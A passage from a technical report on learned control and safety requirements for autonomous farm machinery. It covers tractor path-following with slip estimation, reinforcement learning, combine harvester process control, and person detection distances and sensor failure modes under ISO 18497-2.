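Other researchers learn more of the vehicle model from data. The Koopman study fits a linear predictor to data from a simulated vehicle on soft soil. The predictor is fast enough to run during driving, and engineers can update it. *NeSAM* (2026) reviews learned models that predict an off-road vehicle's motion from camera images and on-board measurements. It finds that these models leave out the soil properties that determine how far a loaded wheel sinks and how easily the soil shears, and it proposes adapting the values of these properties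 during driving. A tractor's load changes whenever it lifts an implement or empties a tank, so this omission would matter more for a tractor than for a test vehicle.

A predictive controller can be unstable even when it finds the exact optimum. Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues compared their method with a predictive controller designed for front-mounted implements. That controller failed to converge when the implement was at the rear. A rear implement has to swing away from the line before it can return to it, and the controller steered hard against this initial movement. Predictive control can also fail when the solver, the software that searches for the best steering command, doesn't find one in time. The machine may then repeat its previous command. Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues avoid this by calculating the command directly from a formula.

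### Reinforcement learning and simulated soil

In reinforcement learning, a neural network steers a simulated tractor through a great many trial runs, and an algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward, for example for staying near the line. Engineers often vary the simulated conditions between runs, a method called domain randomisation, so that the network doesn't depend on one particular soil. The trained network has a success rate in simulation but no mathematical guarantee. Oksanen's best network completed 512 unfamiliar simulated paths without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about 0.6% (at 95% confidence) on similar simulated paths.

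The same study shows that steering accuracy on one machine may not carry over to another. Oksanen trained a network on a simulated tractor with fast steering, where its average distance from the path was about 1.4 cm. He then tested it on a simulation of the Munich tractor, which has a longer wheelbase and takes more than twice as long to start responding to a steering command. The network strayed more than 2 m from the path on 352 of 512 paths. Further training on the Munich model produced the network that later steered most accurately in the field.

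Randomising the delay during training can help with this problem. Oksanen cites an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2018) in which a robot succeeded 89% of the time when trained with varied delays and 29% of the time when trained without them.

Soil is harder to randomise because engineers first need a realistic simulation of it. *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension* (2026) uses the Bekker–Wong equations, which relate a wheel's load to how far it sinks and how much the soil resists. The engineers vary the terrain and its properties during training, and first train separate networks for rocks, steps, ripples and slopes. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that as the researchers varied friction more widely, their vehicles left the track less often but took longer to complete a lap. They also found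 that randomisation alone couldn't make up for an inaccurate model of the vehicle.

Oksanen's training varied the paths but did not include slip or slopes. The best network's root mean square (RMS) error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, rose from 2.8 cm in simulation to 12.6 cm in the field. The error of pure pursuit, a standard hand-written method that steers towards a point ahead on the path, rose from 7.0 cm to 18.5 cm. The simulated and real paths differed, so the change in soil and slope explains only part of these increases.

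Training on randomised slopes would probably not have removed the offset from these networks. They received the tractor's current position, heading and last few steering commands, but not its earlier positions or roll angle. The same inputs can therefore require different steering on different slopes, so these networks could only learn a compromise.

### What the field trials support

| Controller | Machine and ground | Speed | Baseline | Error |
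|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy neural network, Kayacan and colleagues | Small New Holland tractor; soil not stated | Not stated | Conventional controller alone | Mean square 0.18, against 0.26 |
| Prediction with slip estimation, Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues | Field robot, damp grass, implement raised | 1 m/s | Three other controllers | Median 4 cm, against 6–9 cm |
| The same controller | Field robot, cultivated soil, implement working | 1 m/s | Two controllers without prediction | Median 13–14 cm, against 17–22 cm |
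| Best network from reinforcement learning, Oksanen | Munich research tractor, slopes of up to 6.8° | 1 m/s | Pure pursuit | RMS 12.6 cm, against 18.5 cm |

The 2026 trials are better evidence than the fuzzy controller's figure of eight because they compare more methods and describe the conditions more fully. However, the errors in different rows are not comparable. Oksanen measured the error at the rear axle, while Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues measured it at the implement. In the trials on cultivated soil, the measured point was 2 m behind the axle, and the path included bends that this point couldn't follow exactly.

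Medians also don't show the largest errors, which matter most near an obstacle. While the robot swerved on cultivated soil, the largest error was 27 to 51 cm with the predictive controller and 92 to 134 cm with the other two. Even with the predictive controller, an error of half a metre could be enough to hit something.

Learning doesn't ensure accuracy either. Two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, produced four of the networks in Oksanen's trial by writing the networks' numerical settings directly and revising them after simulated tests. All four networks steered the tractor without intervention, but their errors of 19.8 to 27.8 cm were larger than those of pure pursuit.

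Each controller in the Munich trial drove only two comparison lanes on one day, and Ngnepiepaye Wembe and colleagues describe their validation as a small number of field trials. The 2026 tests all ran at about 1 m/s (3.6 km/h), below the 4–10 km/h of the sample requirement. Slip estimation and prediction clearly helped under the conditions tested, but the results are not yet enough to establish a 99% success rate for every permitted combination of soil, slope and speed.

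### Does adaptation make a controller robust?

No engineer can list every soil in advance, but a controller that measures slip as it drives should arguably cope with soils its designers never considered. The trials on damp grass support this, since slip estimation at least halved the error in curves.

Adaptation also takes time, which the argument leaves out. Suppose the tractor in the earlier example drives from level, firm ground onto a slippery side slope and its side slip jumps from 0° to 3°. Even if the controller had the correct new slip value immediately, the tractor would drift about 6 cm before it had turned far enough uphill. If the estimate takes three seconds to cover 63% of the change, a common measure of such a delay, the error peaks at about 12 cm at 1 m/s and 14 cm at 10 km/h. These figures come from the simple model, with its assumed values and no steering delay. With this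 delay in the estimate, the tractor would meet a 10 cm limit in steady driving but exceed it at every such transition.

At 10 km/h, a tractor crosses a 5 m wet strip in 1.8 seconds, and the slip estimate reaches only about 1.4° in that time. When the tractor returns to firm ground, it steers to correct for slip that no longer exists.

A faster estimate is more sensitive to measurement noise. If the sideways errors in the satellite positions at the start and end of a one-second window differ by 2 cm, a tractor at 1 m/s appears to have a side slip of 1.1°. Over three seconds, the same difference produces an error of only 0.4°. The tracked robot in *High Precision Control of Tracked Field Robots* (2021) used three-second windows on a wet, bumpy field. As a compromise, *Receding horizon estimation and control with structured noise blocking* (2018) lets the slip take several values within one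 window. This gave better estimates than a single value at speeds from 1 to 10 m/s, but faster estimates are still more sensitive to noise.

Strong slip can also push the steering to its mechanical limit. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) points out that some stability proofs assume the steering never reaches this limit. Once it does, a better slip estimate doesn't help because the wheels can't turn any further.

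The most dangerous case is a sensor fault that looks like slip. If the reported position drifts sideways at 2 cm per second while the tractor drives straight at 1 m/s, the slip estimator attributes the drift to a plausible side slip of 1.1°, and the controller steers against it. After ten seconds, the tractor is about 20 cm off its line, but the measured error is close to zero. A controller without adaptation would also follow the false position, but its measured error would settle at about 6 cm. Adaptation therefore removes an error that could have warned the supervisor.

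Some faults that look like side slip, such as a constant error in the measured heading, are harmless because compensating for them keeps the tractor on its line. To tell harmful faults from real slip, the machine needs independent information, such as a roll sensor reading that shows whether the ground slopes.

An adaptive controller can still be robust, but the range of conditions must include how quickly the slip may change as well as how large it may become. A suitable test for the sample tractor would be a jump from 0° to 3° of side slip at 10 km/h, with the 10 cm limit applying throughout. The example controller would fail this test with an error of 14 cm. Slowing to 1 m/s would only reduce the error to 12 cm, so the designer would need a faster estimate or a sensor that detects the slope before the tractor starts to slide.

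## Controlling a harvester as the crop changes

A harvester can follow its line to the centimetre and still lose grain or block, because the crop that enters it changes from one metre to the next. A combine's process controller regulates four things:

- Ground speed, which determines how quickly crop enters the machine.
- The height of the header, the wide unit at the front that cuts and gathers the crop.
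- Threshing. A rotating drum or rotor knocks the grain out against a curved grate called the concave. The controller sets the rotor's speed and the gap between rotor and concave.
- Cleaning. A fan blows chaff away while the grain falls through sieves. The controller sets the fan speed and the sieve openings.

| Change in the field | Ground speed | Header | Threshing and cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
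| Denser crop | Must fall to keep the intake constant | Carries a thicker mat of crop | More grain leaves the machine hidden in the straw |
| Damp crop | Must fall, because tough straw clogs more easily | Crop feeds in less evenly | Grain clings to the ears; very dry grain breaks instead |
| Fallen stems | Must fall, because crop arrives in bunches | Knife must run close to the ground to get under the ears | Load comes in surges |
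| Weeds | Must fall in weedy patches | Green stems wrap around the reel | Damp pieces stick to the sieves |
| Another variety | Depends on the new mass of crop per area | Lowest ears or pods hang at a different height | Grain needs a different gap and airflow |
| Slope | Climbing takes engine power that threshing needs | One end may come closer to the ground | Material slides to one side of the sieves |

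The settings also affect each other. A wider concave gap breaks less grain but leaves more of it in the ears, and it changes the mixture that reaches the sieves.

### How much crop enters the machine

Ground speed is the main control. Penn State Extension's *Combine adjustments to minimize corn harvest losses* advises farmers to choose a speed that keeps the flow constant without clogging the machine. The flow Q, in kilograms per second, is

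Q = w × v × m

where w is the cutting width, v the speed and m the mass of crop taken in per square metre. Assume a 9 m header, a speed of 1.5 m/s and 1.2 kg of crop per square metre. The combine then takes in 16.2 kg/s.

Real values of m vary widely. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on fault prediction and speed control system for unmanned combine harvesters*, weighed damp rice from small plots and found 5.6 kg/m² at a cutting height of 15 cm and 4.0 kg/m² at 35 cm. Raising the header can therefore also reduce the intake, but the header may then miss low ears.

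Suppose the combine in the example enters a patch where the crop is 50% denser, at 1.8 kg/m². At 1.5 m/s, the flow jumps to 24.3 kg/s. The speed must fall to 1.0 m/s to bring the flow back to 16.2 kg/s. If the flow sensor reacts two seconds late, about 16 kg of surplus crop enters before the combine starts to slow, as much as it normally takes in each second. Slowing down evenly over another second adds 4 kg.

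Sensors that measure lost grain at the back of the machine react later still, because the crop has to pass through the machine first. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Sensing and Adaptive Control for Low-Loss Soybean Harvesting*, warn that a controller relying on these sensors may act only after the machine has passed the dense patch. Some commercial systems are also slow. According to New Holland's *Combine Automation & Sensing*, its IntelliSense system reacts every 20 seconds, in which time the example combine would travel 30 m. That is fast enough for crop that dries out during the afternoon, but too slow for a dense patch a few metres long.

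### Cameras that look ahead

The stereo cameras on Deere's S7 combines look 28 feet (8.5 m) ahead of the knife, according to AgriNews' *S7 Series of combines boasts new automation* (2024). At 1.5 m/s, the combine covers that distance in 5.7 seconds. Even if the software needs two seconds and braking takes one, the combine can slow to 1.0 m/s before it reaches a dense patch, so it takes in no excess crop.

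This works only if the estimate is right. If the software estimates 1.5 kg/m² instead of the true 1.8, it sets the speed to 1.2 m/s and the flow is 19.4 kg/s, 20% too high. Without a correction, the overload lasts through the whole patch. Over 20 seconds, 65 kg of surplus crop enters the combine, about three times as much as with the late but accurate sensor. If the software estimated 2.4 kg/m², the combine would slow to 0.75 m/s and leave a quarter of its capacity unused.

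Fallen crop is particularly difficult because it is lower than standing crop but weighs about as much. A controller that estimated mass from height alone would speed up when it should slow down. Deere's system also uses satellite images, but they date from the middle of the season, so they can't show wheat that a storm flattened a week before harvest.

The designer can use the camera to set the speed in advance and a sensor inside the machine to correct it. The review *Sensors in Combine Harvesters for Process Monitoring and Control* (2026) recommends this combination, with the measured grain flow as a later check. In the example, an internal sensor with a two-second delay would limit the surplus from the camera's underestimate to about 6 kg, plus a little more during braking.

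Deere's product changes show that the range of conditions a controller is first designed for can be incomplete. John Deere (2025) reported that operators used to switch off the predictive speed control at waterways, ditches and terraces. An update for the 2026 models accounts for this terrain, and another slows the combine in patches of weeds. A driverless combine would have nobody on board to switch the function off, so its designers would have to find such gaps before sale.

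### What field trials of automatic control found

Zhang and colleagues built one of the few systems designed for a driverless combine. Sensors measure the speeds of seven shafts. When crop starts to block a part, the part's drive belt slips and its shaft slows relative to the others. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns boundaries between groups of examples, sorts the readings into normal running, mild clogging, severe clogging and complete blockage. Hand-written fuzzy rules, which use grades such as "slow" and "medium" instead of sharp limits, then set the ground speed.

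The classifier was right in 98.6% of test cases, compared with 77.5% for a version without the improved tuning. However, the researchers had only 1,071 readings, mostly from one field with one variety of rice, and they caused the blockages deliberately by driving faster, cutting lower or adding crop. They also split the readings at random into training and test sets, so readings from the same blockage could end up in both, which makes the test easier than a new field would be. Their stated margin of error of 0.7 percentage points matches the full set of readings. The same formula gives 1.6 points for the roughly 213 readings in the test set.

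Zhang and colleagues then let the system control the combine in somewhat taller, drier rice of the same variety. It slowed the combine within 0.5 to 2 seconds of mild clogging, and no complete blockage occurred. They report no comparison runs without the system, so it is unclear how many blockages it prevented. The software also calculated the intake from ground speed, assuming a constant crop mass, so it could respond to a dense patch only once the belts began to slip.

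Trials in soybeans provide clearer baselines. Wu and colleagues describe a controller that estimates the intake from header height, moisture and images of the channel behind the header, then adjusts the threshing and separation gaps. Grain loss fell from 1.87% to 0.70% and breakage from 3.39% to 2.36%. At a yield of 3 tonnes per hectare, the lower loss would save 35 kg per hectare. A separate controller for the cleaning system used fuzzy rules and cut the cleaning loss from 0.38% to 0.19%, so good results don't always require learning. Wu and colleagues caution that these studies do not establish how much delay the whole machine can tolerate, or whether control remains stable when the load changes rapidly.

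Evidence on commercial systems is weaker:

- Hristova, Veleva and Patev (2026), in *Impact of the CEMOS AUTOMATIC intelligent system on the field performance*, compared two CLAAS combines in badly lodged Bulgarian wheat in July 2023. The one with automatic settings lost up to 1% of the grain at its rotor, and the other lost 1–3%. The trial lasted about four hours, and the losses came from the machines' own displays. The second combine kept the same settings throughout, so it was a poor substitute for an attentive operator. Some of the paper's figures also conflict, including a yield about ten times lower than the harvested weight implies.
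- The Furrow's *Increasing harvest productivity with AI*, an article in Deere's own magazine, describes a 2025 trial in German wheat. A Deere employee caught lost grain in a tray and weighed it, which is a better method. The automatic settings kept losses within a target range of 1%, while losses under an experienced operator varied and were sometimes considerably higher. The article gives no figures for the operator.
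- Manufacturers' headline figures are hard to assess. John Deere's *Ultimate Technology Package* promises "up to 20% higher productivity" from predictive speed control. New Holland claims 25% more throughput and 33% less grain loss than a competitor's automation.

Neither wheat trial describes the data used to develop the software, so the trials can't show how well it works in fields or years outside that data.

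Learned control of header height is at an earlier stage. *Video-based Prediction for Header-height Control of a Combine Harvester*, by Liu, Reibman and colleagues, describes software that uses a classifier to recognise crop in video images and predicts when to lift the header at the end of the crop. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give its accuracy as 0.902 for soybeans and 0.935 for wheat in *The Status of Intelligent Control Technology for the Working Height*, but point out that it can't predict when to lower the header again. They consider neural-network, predictive and adaptive control of the header still experimental. In the studies they reviewed, sensors that touch the ground had average errors of 1 to 11 mm, while contactless sensors such as cameras and lidar had errors of 2 to 25 mm.

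Small datasets are common in this field. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization of Combine Harvester Operating Parameters for Rear-Discharge Grain Loss Minimization* (2026), a preprint on rice, models grain loss from four settings using 30 test runs. A full quadratic equation in four variables has 15 coefficients, or one for every two runs. A neural network usually has more parameters to fit.

### Failures that can injure people or damage the machine

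Most errors in process control only waste grain, but a header strike, a blockage or a collision during unloading can injure someone or wreck the machine.

A header that runs a few centimetres too high leaves soybean pods on the plants, and one that runs too low can scoop up soil or strike the ground. The quickest controller in the review by Zhao and colleagues had a response time of 0.625 seconds, during which a combine at 1.5 m/s travels 94 cm. If the ground rises 10 cm over that distance, a header running 8 cm above it could hit the ground before lifting far enough. This can happen even when the average height error is only 4 mm. The designer can limit the speed, but the combine may then have to move very slowly. *Design of an Integrated Controller for a Sweeping Mechanism* describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers limited a combine to 0.64 km/h to protect it from abrupt changes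 in the ground.

A blockage delays work and brings a person to the machine to clear it. The fuzzy rules in the rice combine control only the ground speed, so they can stop the wheels while the threshing drum keeps turning. This may help clear mild clogging, but it is dangerous if someone assumes the stationary combine is off. A driverless machine therefore needs a separate rule that, before anyone can reach the tools, stops them and prevents a restart. Slipping belts are another hazard. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a severe blockage, the belts gave off black smoke, and hot belts could ignite nearby dry straw.

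Unloading on the move requires two heavy vehicles to drive close together. Deere says operators unload about ten times an hour and that it divides their attention. Its new camera on the unloading auger, the tube that carries grain out of the combine, measures how full the cart is and sends small position corrections to the tractor. A wrong position command could cause a collision, which is more serious than the grain spilled by a wrong fill estimate. In the German trial, the tractors were a different make from the combine and could not accept its commands, so the drivers coordinated the unloading themselves. Without drivers, the two machines would need a coordinated response to a lost connection, such as steering apart before they stop.

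### New seasons, regions and varieties

A controller trained on last year's wheat may have to handle a new variety, a wetter summer or worn threshing parts this year. Engineers call this difference between training data and operating conditions a distribution shift. In *Intelligent Perception and Control Technologies for Combine Harvesters in Complex Agricultural Environments*, Liang and Hu (2026) list sensing delay and poor transfer between conditions among the main barriers to deployment. According to the sensor review, one cause of poor transfer is that different crops produce different mixtures of grain and straw, which strike a loss sensor differently, so the sensor often needs new thresholds or even a different mounting position.

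With the automatic settings on Deere's S7, the display shows grain losses on a scale from 1 to 10, which the operator has to calibrate against weighed grain. If a reading of 3 meant a 1% loss in one variety and 2% in another, a controller that held the reading at 3 would let the loss double when the harvester moved from the first variety to the second, and the operator would see no change on the display.

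Some people expect more training data to solve the problem. The German farmer in The Furrow's article saw it as an advantage that Deere has so many connected machines that can learn from each other. Data from many farms does help, since a condition that is new to one combine may be familiar to another. But a simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose that the correct calibration of a loss sensor varies between fields by a typical 10%, for reasons the machine does not measure. A model trained on F fields, with plenty of readings from each, then has a typical error in a new field of

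10% × √(1 + 1/F)

The error is 14% with training data from one field, 10.2% with 20 fields and still 10% with a million. Data from more fields makes the estimate of the average calibration more precise, but doesn't show how the new field differs from that average. Extra readings from the same field don't help at all. The calculation also assumes that the new field resembles those in the training data, so the error could be larger in a region with a different climate or other crop varieties.

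More data can reduce the 10% itself if the machine measures what causes the variation. If moisture causes most of the variation, a moisture sensor and training data from damp and dry fields would let the model correct for moisture. No sensor will measure every cause, though, and next year's weather and varieties may produce combinations that no fleet has recorded.

Fleet data is also hard to label. Thousands of combines can upload their sensor readings, but someone has to catch and weigh the lost grain to find out how much loss those readings represent. Without such measurements, a larger dataset may just repeat the sensor's error.

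Measuring in the new field is more effective. If the operator weighed the losses ten times, with a typical error of 20% each time, and combined the results with the trained model, the calibration error would fall from 10% to about 5%. A loss requirement for a harvester with a learned controller should therefore state when the farmer must recalibrate, for example at each change of variety, and how large the loss may become before recalibration.

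## Detecting people and obstacles in dust, rain, fog and tall crops

A person detector has to work the first time someone steps in front of the machine, whereas a farmer can recalibrate a loss sensor after a poor first pass. The detector also has to work early enough for the machine to stop, so a requirement for it starts with the distance at which it must detect a person.

### How far ahead the machine must detect a person

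A tractor that drives at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes with a deceleration of a covers v·t + v²/(2a) before it stands still. Stopping takes t + v/a seconds, and during that time the person may keep walking towards the tractor at speed w. The required detection distance is therefore

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + w·(t + v/a) + margin

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a person walking towards the machine at 1.6 m/s, the required detection distance at 12 km/h is about 7.9 m, of which the person's approach accounts for 3.5 m. At 20 km/h, a speed two-thirds higher, the distance roughly doubles to about 15.7 m. Both figures exclude the margin for errors in the measured distance. On a combine, the cameras may sit several metres behind the knife, and the designer has to add that length.

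Factory engineers use a similar calculation from ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010), which bases the minimum distance between a sensor and a dangerous machine on the person's approach speed and the time the machine takes to stop. The tractor formula adds the distance the tractor itself travels. ISO bases its approach speeds on walking and arm movements, and leaves out running, jumping and falling. If a child ran at 4 m/s towards a tractor travelling at 12 km/h, the minimum distance would rise from 7.9 m to 13.1 m.

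People also approach from the side. Someone can walk 3.5 m before a tractor travelling at 12 km/h stops, so the sensors have to cover a strip at least that wide on both sides of the machine and its implement. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which surveys safety systems for orchard robots, describes an autonomous tractor with blind spots at its sides and rear, and below its forward sensors.

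### Permissible speed

The detection range is often fixed by the weather, and the designer then has to work out how fast the tractor may drive. If D is the detection range minus the margin, the highest permissible speed is

v = √((a·t + w)² + 2a·(D − w·t)) − (a·t + w)

The table uses the same reaction time and walking speed, with an assumed margin of 2 m. The decelerations are also assumptions.

| Ground and load | Deceleration | Top speed, 15 m detection range | Top speed, 8 m detection range |
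|---|---|---|---|
| Firm soil, light implement | 2 m/s² | 17.5 km/h | 9.5 km/h |
| Firm soil, heavy implement | 1.5 m/s² | 14.9 km/h | 8.1 km/h |
| Wet soil | 1 m/s² | 11.8 km/h | 6.3 km/h |

A cultivator working in the soil helps slow the tractor, so the worst case for a heavy implement is usually when the tractor carries it raised or pulls it on wheels without brakes. A 10% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s², the same effect as the wet soil in the table.

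A fixed speed limit has to suit the worst permitted combination of conditions, which makes the tractor slow on a clear, dry day. The alternative is to calculate the limit while the tractor is working. The orchard survey describes a system that did something like this. It combined cameras with a nodding lidar and output a safe speed instead of a simple command to stop.

### What weather and dirt do to each sensor

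Four types of sensor can detect people at these distances. Cameras and lidar use visible or near-infrared light, radar uses radio waves at least a few millimetres long, and thermal cameras measure the heat that objects radiate.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Contrast falls | Echo weakens; the cloud produces its own echoes | Little effect | Often better than an ordinary camera in thin dust |
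| Fog | Contrast falls | As in dust | Little effect | Range falls, sometimes as much as a camera's |
| Rain | Drops on the lens distort the image | Drops scatter the beam | Some loss in heavy rain | Wet clothes hide body heat |
| Low sun | Glare and deep shadows | More background noise | No effect | Sun-warmed ground can mask a person |
| Mud on the sensor | Blocks part of the view | Blocks part of the view | Thick, wet mud weakens the signal | Blocks part of the view |
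| Tall crop | Stems hide the person | Stems block most beams | Echoes from the crop mask the person | Stems hide the person |

Fog and dust affect lidar more than cameras because a lidar pulse has to cross them twice. A common approximation is that an object at distance d keeps a share exp(−3d/V) of its contrast, where the visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. In a dust cloud with a visibility of 15 m, a person 8 m away keeps about 20% of their contrast, but only about 4% of the normal lidar echo returns. A camera may still detect the person at 20% contrast, depending on its software and on how well the person stood out to begin with.

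At 50 m visibility, the limit in the sample requirement, the same person keeps 62% of their contrast. This limit therefore leaves a reasonable margin for fog, but it does not account for mud on the lens.

Mud on a camera is particularly dangerous because it can hide the same person in image after image. If a tractor drives straight towards someone who is not moving, that person stays in nearly the same part of the image, so the mud can keep covering them. A splash that blocks 5° of the view covers an area 70 cm across at a distance of 8 m. It would hide someone lying with their feet towards the tractor until they were less than 6 m away, which is too late to stop from 12 km/h.

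### A person lying in the crop

A person lying in a field because they are ill, injured, asleep or drunk is hard to detect and can't move out of the machine's way.

A horizontal lidar, like the one at the front of the tractor in the orchard survey, can miss a person lying on the ground. If it scans at a height of 60 cm on level ground, its beam passes over a body 25 cm high at every distance. Uneven ground tilts the beam. When the front of the tractor pitches up by 3°, the beam is about 1 m high at a distance of 8 m, so it can pass over a crouching person as well.

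Tall crops hide people and obstacles. If a camera is 3 m above the ground and a person lies 8 m away in wheat 75 cm tall, the line of sight runs through about 1.5 m of stems and leaves. Even from 2 m away, it runs through 60 cm. The stems and leaves also obstruct lidar and thermal cameras mounted in the same place. Radar waves can pass through some vegetation, but the plants produce their own echoes, which are stronger when the plants are damp.

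Learned detectors may also have been trained on too few examples of people in this position, since street image datasets mostly show people upright. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) introduces a large set of stereo videos of people in orchards and questions whether progress in detecting people in cities carries over to off-road settings.

In the distance formula, the approach speed w is zero for a person lying still. If the sensors detect the person at 4 m and the margin is 2 m, a tractor may drive at up to 7.2 km/h on firm soil and 5.6 km/h on wet soil. If the sensors detect the person only at 2 m, no speed is low enough.

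### What ISO 18497-2 asks for

ISO 18497-2, the part of the farm machinery standard on obstacle protection, states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. ISO therefore wants both the manufacturer and the operator to know a system's limitations. This part applies when a manufacturer uses obstacle protection to reduce a significant risk of contact with people or objects, but doesn't cover forestry or public roads.

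The design has to prevent four kinds of error: failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it too late, misclassifying it, and placing it in the wrong location. ISO lists 18 typical causes of missed or late detection, including crops, dust, low light, direct sun, a person at the same temperature as their surroundings, and other programs slowing down the processor. A slower processor lengthens the reaction time, and at 12 km/h an extra 0.3 seconds adds 1.5 m to the required distance.

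For learned software, the most relevant cause is a model that interprets real conditions poorly because of its training or validation. The standard doesn't specify how much training is enough.

Taken literally, the duty to prevent missed detections is impossible to meet, given that no sensor is perfect. A manufacturer has to turn it into a probability, a distance and a set of conditions before an engineer can check it. Other parts of the standard help with this:

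- Warning and hazard zones. A person in the warning zone triggers an alarm, and a person in the hazard zone triggers a stop. ISO gives its advice on these zones in an informative annex, so it is a recommendation. With the values assumed above, the hazard zone at 12 km/h would reach about 10 m ahead, including the 2 m margin. Giving a person who keeps walking towards the tractor three seconds' warning before they reach that zone would take another 15 m.
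- Operational limits. The design has to restrict users from adjusting the system beyond the limits set by the manufacturer. A farmer in a hurry could then not make the detector less sensitive than the manufacturer allows.
- Monitoring. The European edition of ISO 18497-2 links this clause to legal requirements on warnings and information for people, so it probably concerns, at least in part, how a supervisor learns of a problem.
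- Faults. The same edition links the clause on faults to the reliability of control systems and to the loss of power. A machine that can no longer detect people needs a defined response.

For the sample tractor, the operational limits would include the minimum visibility and the maximum speed for each level of grip.

### Why a detection rate per image is misleading

Researchers often test a detector on a set of images and report the percentage of people it found. The percentage is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't give the chance that a tractor will miss someone.

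Suppose a detector can first recognise a person at 15 m, and the tractor must start reacting by the time the person is 9.9 m away. If the tractor drives at 12 km/h and the person walks towards it, they approach each other at 4.9 m/s. The detector then has about one second to recognise the person, or ten images at ten frames per second.

If a detector finds people in 95% of images and its errors are independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten images is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But another detector with the same score per image could find 95% of people every time and never find the other 5%, perhaps because they wear straw-coloured clothes.

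Real detectors are somewhere in between. If a miss in one image makes a miss in the next 90% likely, the chance of ten misses in a row is

0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.9%

That is about one person in 50. A detector tends to repeat its mistakes from one image to the next, because the person's posture, the sun and the mud on the lens hardly change within a second. Doubling the number of images per second therefore doesn't help much.

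Detection should therefore be measured per encounter. The requirement could state, for example, that in each permitted condition, and in at least a given share of encounters, the machine detects an approaching person before they come closer than the required distance. The encounters also have to vary, because a hundred approaches by one person in one jacket are weak evidence of how well the machine detects other people in other clothes.

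### False alarms as a requirement

ISO's examples of misclassification include grass or crop that the machine could drive through but classifies as an obstacle. Under the standard, a false alarm is therefore also a failure of the detection system.

False alarms, like misses, tend to persist from one image to the next. A bush that looks like a crouching person may do so in 30 successive images, which causes one stop rather than 30. Waiting for three matching images before stopping mainly removes brief errors, such as a flash of reflected sunlight. It would not remove the false alarm from the bush, and it would add 1 m to the required distance at 12 km/h.

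The same bush can also stop the tractor on several passes. A tractor with a 3 m cultivator and a hazard zone extending 3.5 m beyond each side of it monitors a strip 10 m wide. If its passes are 3 m apart, the bush lies inside the zone on three or four of them. Narrowing the zone would reduce these stops, but the tractor might then fail to stop for someone walking in from the side.

A limit on unnecessary stops should be set in hours of work, as in the sample requirement, and apply to each condition separately, because ten hours without a stop on a clear day are little evidence of how the machine will perform in dust. The sample limit allows one unnecessary stop in ten hours, or about 30 hectares at 10 km/h, so a developer needs recordings from large areas to check it.

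### Measured results in farm conditions

To use the distance formula with confidence, an engineer needs to know how often a detector misses people at each distance in each condition. Much of the public research instead provides other data, such as recordings for testing detectors or measurements of image quality.

*FieldSAFE* (2017) describes about two hours of recordings from a tractor mowing a 3.3-hectare field in Denmark. The researchers placed adult and child mannequins, barrels, rocks and other objects in the field. In a separate session, four people walked around at random, repeatedly crossed the tractor's path, and sometimes stood, sat or lay down. The varied postures are valuable, but the recordings come from one field on one October day and show only four moving people, even though a camera taking ten images a second would produce 72,000 images in two hours.

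More recently, Lee and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich measured the accuracy of their image-quality safety model, the camera monitor described earlier. The model judged about 90% of validation images correctly, but this figure does not measure the share of people that a tractor detects.

The value of the 90% accuracy figure depends on how many of the images were unusable. If nine in ten were usable, a monitor that approved every image would also score 90%. Suppose the monitor correctly classifies 90% of usable images and 90% of unusable ones, and that 5% of the images in a working day are unusable. Only about 0.6% of the images it approves are then unusable. This helps, but usable images that it wrongly rejects make up 9.5% of all images and two-thirds of its rejections. If the tractor stopped at every rejection, it would hardly get any work done.

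Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, tested a later version on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered with raindrops or overexposed. It did better, sorting images into safe and unsafe with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy, which means it misclassified between about 18 and 38 of them. At 98% accuracy on both good and bad images, the monitor in the example would wrongly reject only 1.9% of all images.

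These five categories leave out airborne dust and darkness, both common in fieldwork. The team reports about 98% accuracy in predefined hazardous scenarios in *ICRA 2025*, a question-and-answer page from MIRMI, the university's robotics institute, and says that realistic low-quality images were difficult to generate. A monitor that scores well on imitation dirt could do worse with real mud, so its accuracy in new fields remains uncertain.

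The model also can't solve the problem of wheat hiding a person. An image-quality monitor can detect that the camera is working badly, but not that the crop is blocking its view. It will rate a sharp, well-lit image as good even if someone is lying behind the stems.

Hand-written rules are a simpler way to check images. *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision* presents such rules and demonstrates them on farm images. A rule might reject any image in which more than a fifth of the pixels are completely white. An engineer can inspect the rules line by line, and the researchers hypothesise that this will make it easier to comply with safety standards. Such rules may miss combinations of mild problems that a learned model could recognise.

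### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is the usual way to compensate for the weaknesses of each one. ISO notes that one system can combine complementary technologies to improve obstacle protection. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) describes the QUAD-AV project, which set out to build a multi-sensor platform for tractors and harvesters. The project's researchers warn against relying on a map of the field, because people or nature may have changed the terrain since it was mapped.

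Suppose a camera misses people in 5% of encounters and a radar misses them in 10%. If the tractor stops whenever either sensor detects someone and their misses are independent, it misses people in only 0.5% of encounters. But suppose dense crop hides the person from both sensors in 2% of encounters. If each sensor's overall miss rate stays the same and their other misses are independent, the tractor's miss rate rises to about 2.2%. Adding another sensor in the same place helps very little when most of the tractor's misses have a shared cause. For example, a thermal camera that misses 10% of people, including those same hidden ones, would only reduce the rate to about 2.0%.

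Several causes can affect more than one sensor:

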